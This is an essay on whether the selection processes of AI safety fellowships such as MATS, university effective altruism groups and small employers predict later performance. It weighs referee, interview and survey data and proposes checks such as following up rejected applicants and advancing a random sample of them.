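In the summer 2026 round, mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those who didn't, according to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*. Whether having such a referee predicts good work is less clear. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covers 86 fellows in cohort 9. The 32 with an AI safety referee got an average rating of 7.65, compared with 7.31 for the others. Among the 59 fellows with complete records, having an AI safety referee did not help predict ratings once MATS accounted for reviewers' marks for the application.

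Academic referees in machine learning showed the opposite pattern. In 2026, mentors ranked 11.3% of applicants who had one and 7.1% of those who didn't. But in cohort 9, the 40 fellows with such a referee got lower ratings than the 46 without one (7.18 against 7.67). Mentors may give these referees too much weight, or people who got in without one may have had to be better in other ways, as with the weak coders. Neither comparison comes with a margin of error.

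Later publications are a more objective outcome than ratings. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that formulas based on application features scored a fellow who later published above one who didn't in 72% to 78% of pairs. Reviewers' marks for publication record contributed most in cohorts 8 and 9. But MATS tested each formula on the same fellows it had used to build it, and one cohort had only 21 fellows. In cohort 9, only 13 of the 87 fellows had published anything yet. People who have published before may also work in areas where papers come quickly, so the result is weak evidence that they do better research.

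About a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants had applied to MATS before. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of these 567 people and 6.2% of first-time applicants. Among people on the experimental track who reached the mentors, the figures were 25.9% and 14.6%. MATS says the gap narrows a lot at that stage, but returning applicants were still about 1.8 times as likely to be ranked.

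These results measure selection, not performance, but they could help MATS find strong applicants it rejected. Mentors wanted 86 people who had applied before, most of whom had presumably been turned down. Some will have improved since or learned to write a better application, but others may have been good enough the first time. MATS could give both applications from each person to a reviewer who doesn't know which is newer. If the reviewer often finds the older one just as strong, MATS probably rejected some of these people by mistake.

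### Two student groups

Similar checks by university effective altruism groups reached different results. Yale's group interviewed applicants for an introductory discussion programme, scored them from 1 to 5 on six qualities, and usually admitted the people with the highest totals, about 15 in all. The organisers recommended this approach to other groups until they noticed that a few people who had barely got in had become some of the most active members.

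They then ranked the participants in each round by how involved they became. People who went on to run the group ranked highest, followed by those who joined its board, led discussions or attended events, and people who dropped out ranked lowest. In four rounds from 2019 and 2020, the correlations between interview rank and involvement were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07.

Several readers objected that Yale had looked only at people it admitted. One pointed out that height hardly predicts pay among professional basketball players, yet teams are right to choose tall players. The organisers replied that the restriction was mild because they had interviewed only 22 people in the spring rounds and admitted most of them. But the samples were tiny, and in spring 2019 the margin of error ran from −0.75 to 0.5.

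The four rounds together are more informative, with an average correlation of about −0.04 and a margin of error of roughly −0.36 to 0.30. If interview scores had correlated 0.5 with involvement among everyone interviewed, the correlation among those admitted should have been about 0.34, which these results make unlikely. A correlation of 0.3 would have shrunk to about 0.2, which is within the margin of error. Yale's interviews probably didn't predict involvement very well, but they may have had some predictive value.

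Yale couldn't learn much from the people it rejected. The organisers knew of about three who later became involved, and all of them had first reapplied and completed the programme. Taking part seems to be how people become involved, so the rejected applicants' absence doesn't show that Yale was right to reject them. The group decided to accept everyone who met a basic standard, and to guarantee a later place to anyone it had no room for. This was sensible whatever the true correlation, because each additional participant took few extra resources.

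The group at the London School of Economics found that its application scores moderately predicted later involvement. But high marks for the written answers predicted less involvement, mainly because of the marks for open-mindedness and commitment. A reader suggested that these marks might have measured something else, such as willingness to give the expected answer. For example, to judge open-mindedness, the group had asked applicants to describe a time when evidence changed their minds, which may partly test the ability to produce a good story. The organiser found this plausible but thought the small sample was a more likely explanation.

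The two groups used different questions, so their results don't directly conflict. Both also measured involvement in the group, which isn't the same as doing good. A student who leaves the group to work full time on vaccines would rank near the bottom on Yale's measure. Groups that choose the keenest applicants may pick people who would have become involved without the programme.

### What alumni figures can show

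Programmes more often point to what their alumni do now. MATS says about 80% of its alumni still work in AI safety. That figure combines the effects of choosing people well, training them well and recruiting people who were already determined to do this work, so it can't show on its own whether the selection works.

To check its selection, MATS would need to know whether fellows with higher application scores were more likely to stay in the field, or did better work there. An average over all fellows can't show this. If 80% of both the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring fellows stayed, the scores would not have helped MATS predict who would stay. Measuring success by retention also counts a mediocre researcher who stays as a success, and a fellow who leaves to do valuable work in government as a failure.

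Alumni surveys also miss people who don't reply. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. MATS reports that 68% of those who replied had published work on AI alignment during or since the programme. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 31%, if none of the others had published, to 85%, if all of them had. Alumni who are doing well are probably more willing to reply.

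*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programmes that train people for AI safety. None had published a comparison with the applicants it rejected, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. BlueDot reports that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define such roles or explain how it got the figure. In MATS's survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters suspects that people this motivated would often have entered the field anyway.

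She proposes comparing applicants just above a programme's cut-off with those just below it, for instance by checking who works full time on AI safety 18 months later. The two groups should be almost equally able, so a difference in their careers would mostly be due to the programme. An unpublished comparison of this kind by ARENA, a technical training programme, found that attending made a difference to people near the cut-off, though perhaps only because having attended looked good to employers.

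This design measures how a programme affects borderline applicants, rather than how well it selects. If people just below the cut-off do as well as those just above it, the programme may have chosen badly, or it may have chosen well and taught its participants little.

A programme could use the same records to check its selection by looking only at rejected applicants. None of them took part, so the programme can't be the reason that some did better than others. Their scores also vary more than those of its fellows, which makes a link between scores and later success easier to detect. If a score correlates 0.5 with later success in the whole pool and the programme admits the top 10%, the correlation is about 0.44 among those rejected and 0.23 among those admitted.

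The jobs candidates get later are an imperfect measure of success, because other employers also make mistakes. If those employers all favour famous universities, a score that rewards famous universities will seem to work.

### How an employer can test its own choices

Abraham Rowe, the recruiter who wrote *Recruitment is extremely important and impactful*, has rarely seen organisations look at how rejected candidates later performed, or backtest their hiring by comparing old scores with later performance. A former head of the Center for AI Policy replied that many organisations are too small for this. A group with six months of funding and one or two posts to fill has little reason to spend dozens of hours improving its process, and would get too little data to learn from. A staff member at Animal Charity Evaluators said the organisation would like to do these checks but couldn't spare the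 time.

They are right about correlations, because an employer needs about 145 hires to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.23, which takes 36 years at four hires a year. Twenty such employers could reach that number in under two years by sharing their records, if they scored candidates and judged performance in the same way. The Animal Charity Evaluators employee suggested that a central body such as Animal Advocacy Careers could coordinate this for animal charities, and Rowe agreed that it could work.

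But a small employer can check its assessors' predictions sooner. Before making an offer, each assessor could privately write down the chance that the candidate will do well, along with their main worry. The employer should define "well" in advance, for example as the manager saying after a year that they would hire the person again. It should ask the manager before anyone looks up the predictions. If assessors gave ten hires an 80% chance each, about eight should work out. If those predictions were accurate, five or fewer would work out only about 3% of the time, so ten hires can be enough to reveal serious overconfidence.

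Keeping each assessor's scores separate also shows whether they agree. One manager in industry reviewed a failed hiring round and found that the panel members had different ideas of what made a strong candidate, which the combined score had hidden.

The employer can then follow the careers of the people it turned down. A commenter on *Some surprising hiring practices I follow* finds it informative to notice which of them do great work at similar organisations, and to ask whether the job was different or the hiring process missed something. Noticing only the successes would make the process look worse than it is, so the employer should decide in advance whom to look up. It could check what every finalist and 30 random people from the first stage are doing 18 months later. Much of this information is public. Whoever judges these people's careers shouldn't know their hiring scores. Thomas-Walters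 warns that applicants supplied their details for a hiring decision, so a programme needs their consent or another documented legal basis to use them for research. In future rounds, a tick box on the application form would obtain that consent.

The most direct check is to advance a small random share of rejected applicants and see how they do, as another commenter on Hutchinson's post suggested. Suppose 300 people apply and 40 pass the first screen. The employer randomly picks 20 of the 260 who failed and gives all 60 people the same work test, without telling the markers who failed the screen.

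| Randomly advanced people who pass the test | Estimate for all 260 | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0 | up to about 36 |
| 4 of 20 | 52 | about 15 to 114 |

Four passes would be strong evidence that the screen is rejecting people who can do the test. No passes would be reassuring but not conclusive. If nobody passed in three rounds, the upper limit would fall to about 13 people per round. Passing a work test doesn't prove that someone can do the job, so the employer should interview those who pass, like anyone else. If each test takes two hours at $40 an hour, the extra 20 cost $1,600 plus the time to mark them.

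An employer deciding whether to lower the bar slightly should sample rejected applicants from just below it. To estimate how many good people the screen misses in total, the employer has to sample from everyone it rejected.

Fellowships could go further and fill some places by choosing at random among borderline applicants. Kidd has argued against doing this at MATS. He says that mentors volunteer their time and want only the best fellows, and that very powerful AI may be only a few years away, so even a slightly weaker cohort could be a significant loss. These are reasons not to assign fellows to mentors by lottery, but they don't rule out randomising at earlier stages. MATS could add 30 randomly chosen applications from below its cut-off to the ones mentors read, without telling mentors which they are. The mentors would spend a little longer reading and would still choose every fellow themselves.
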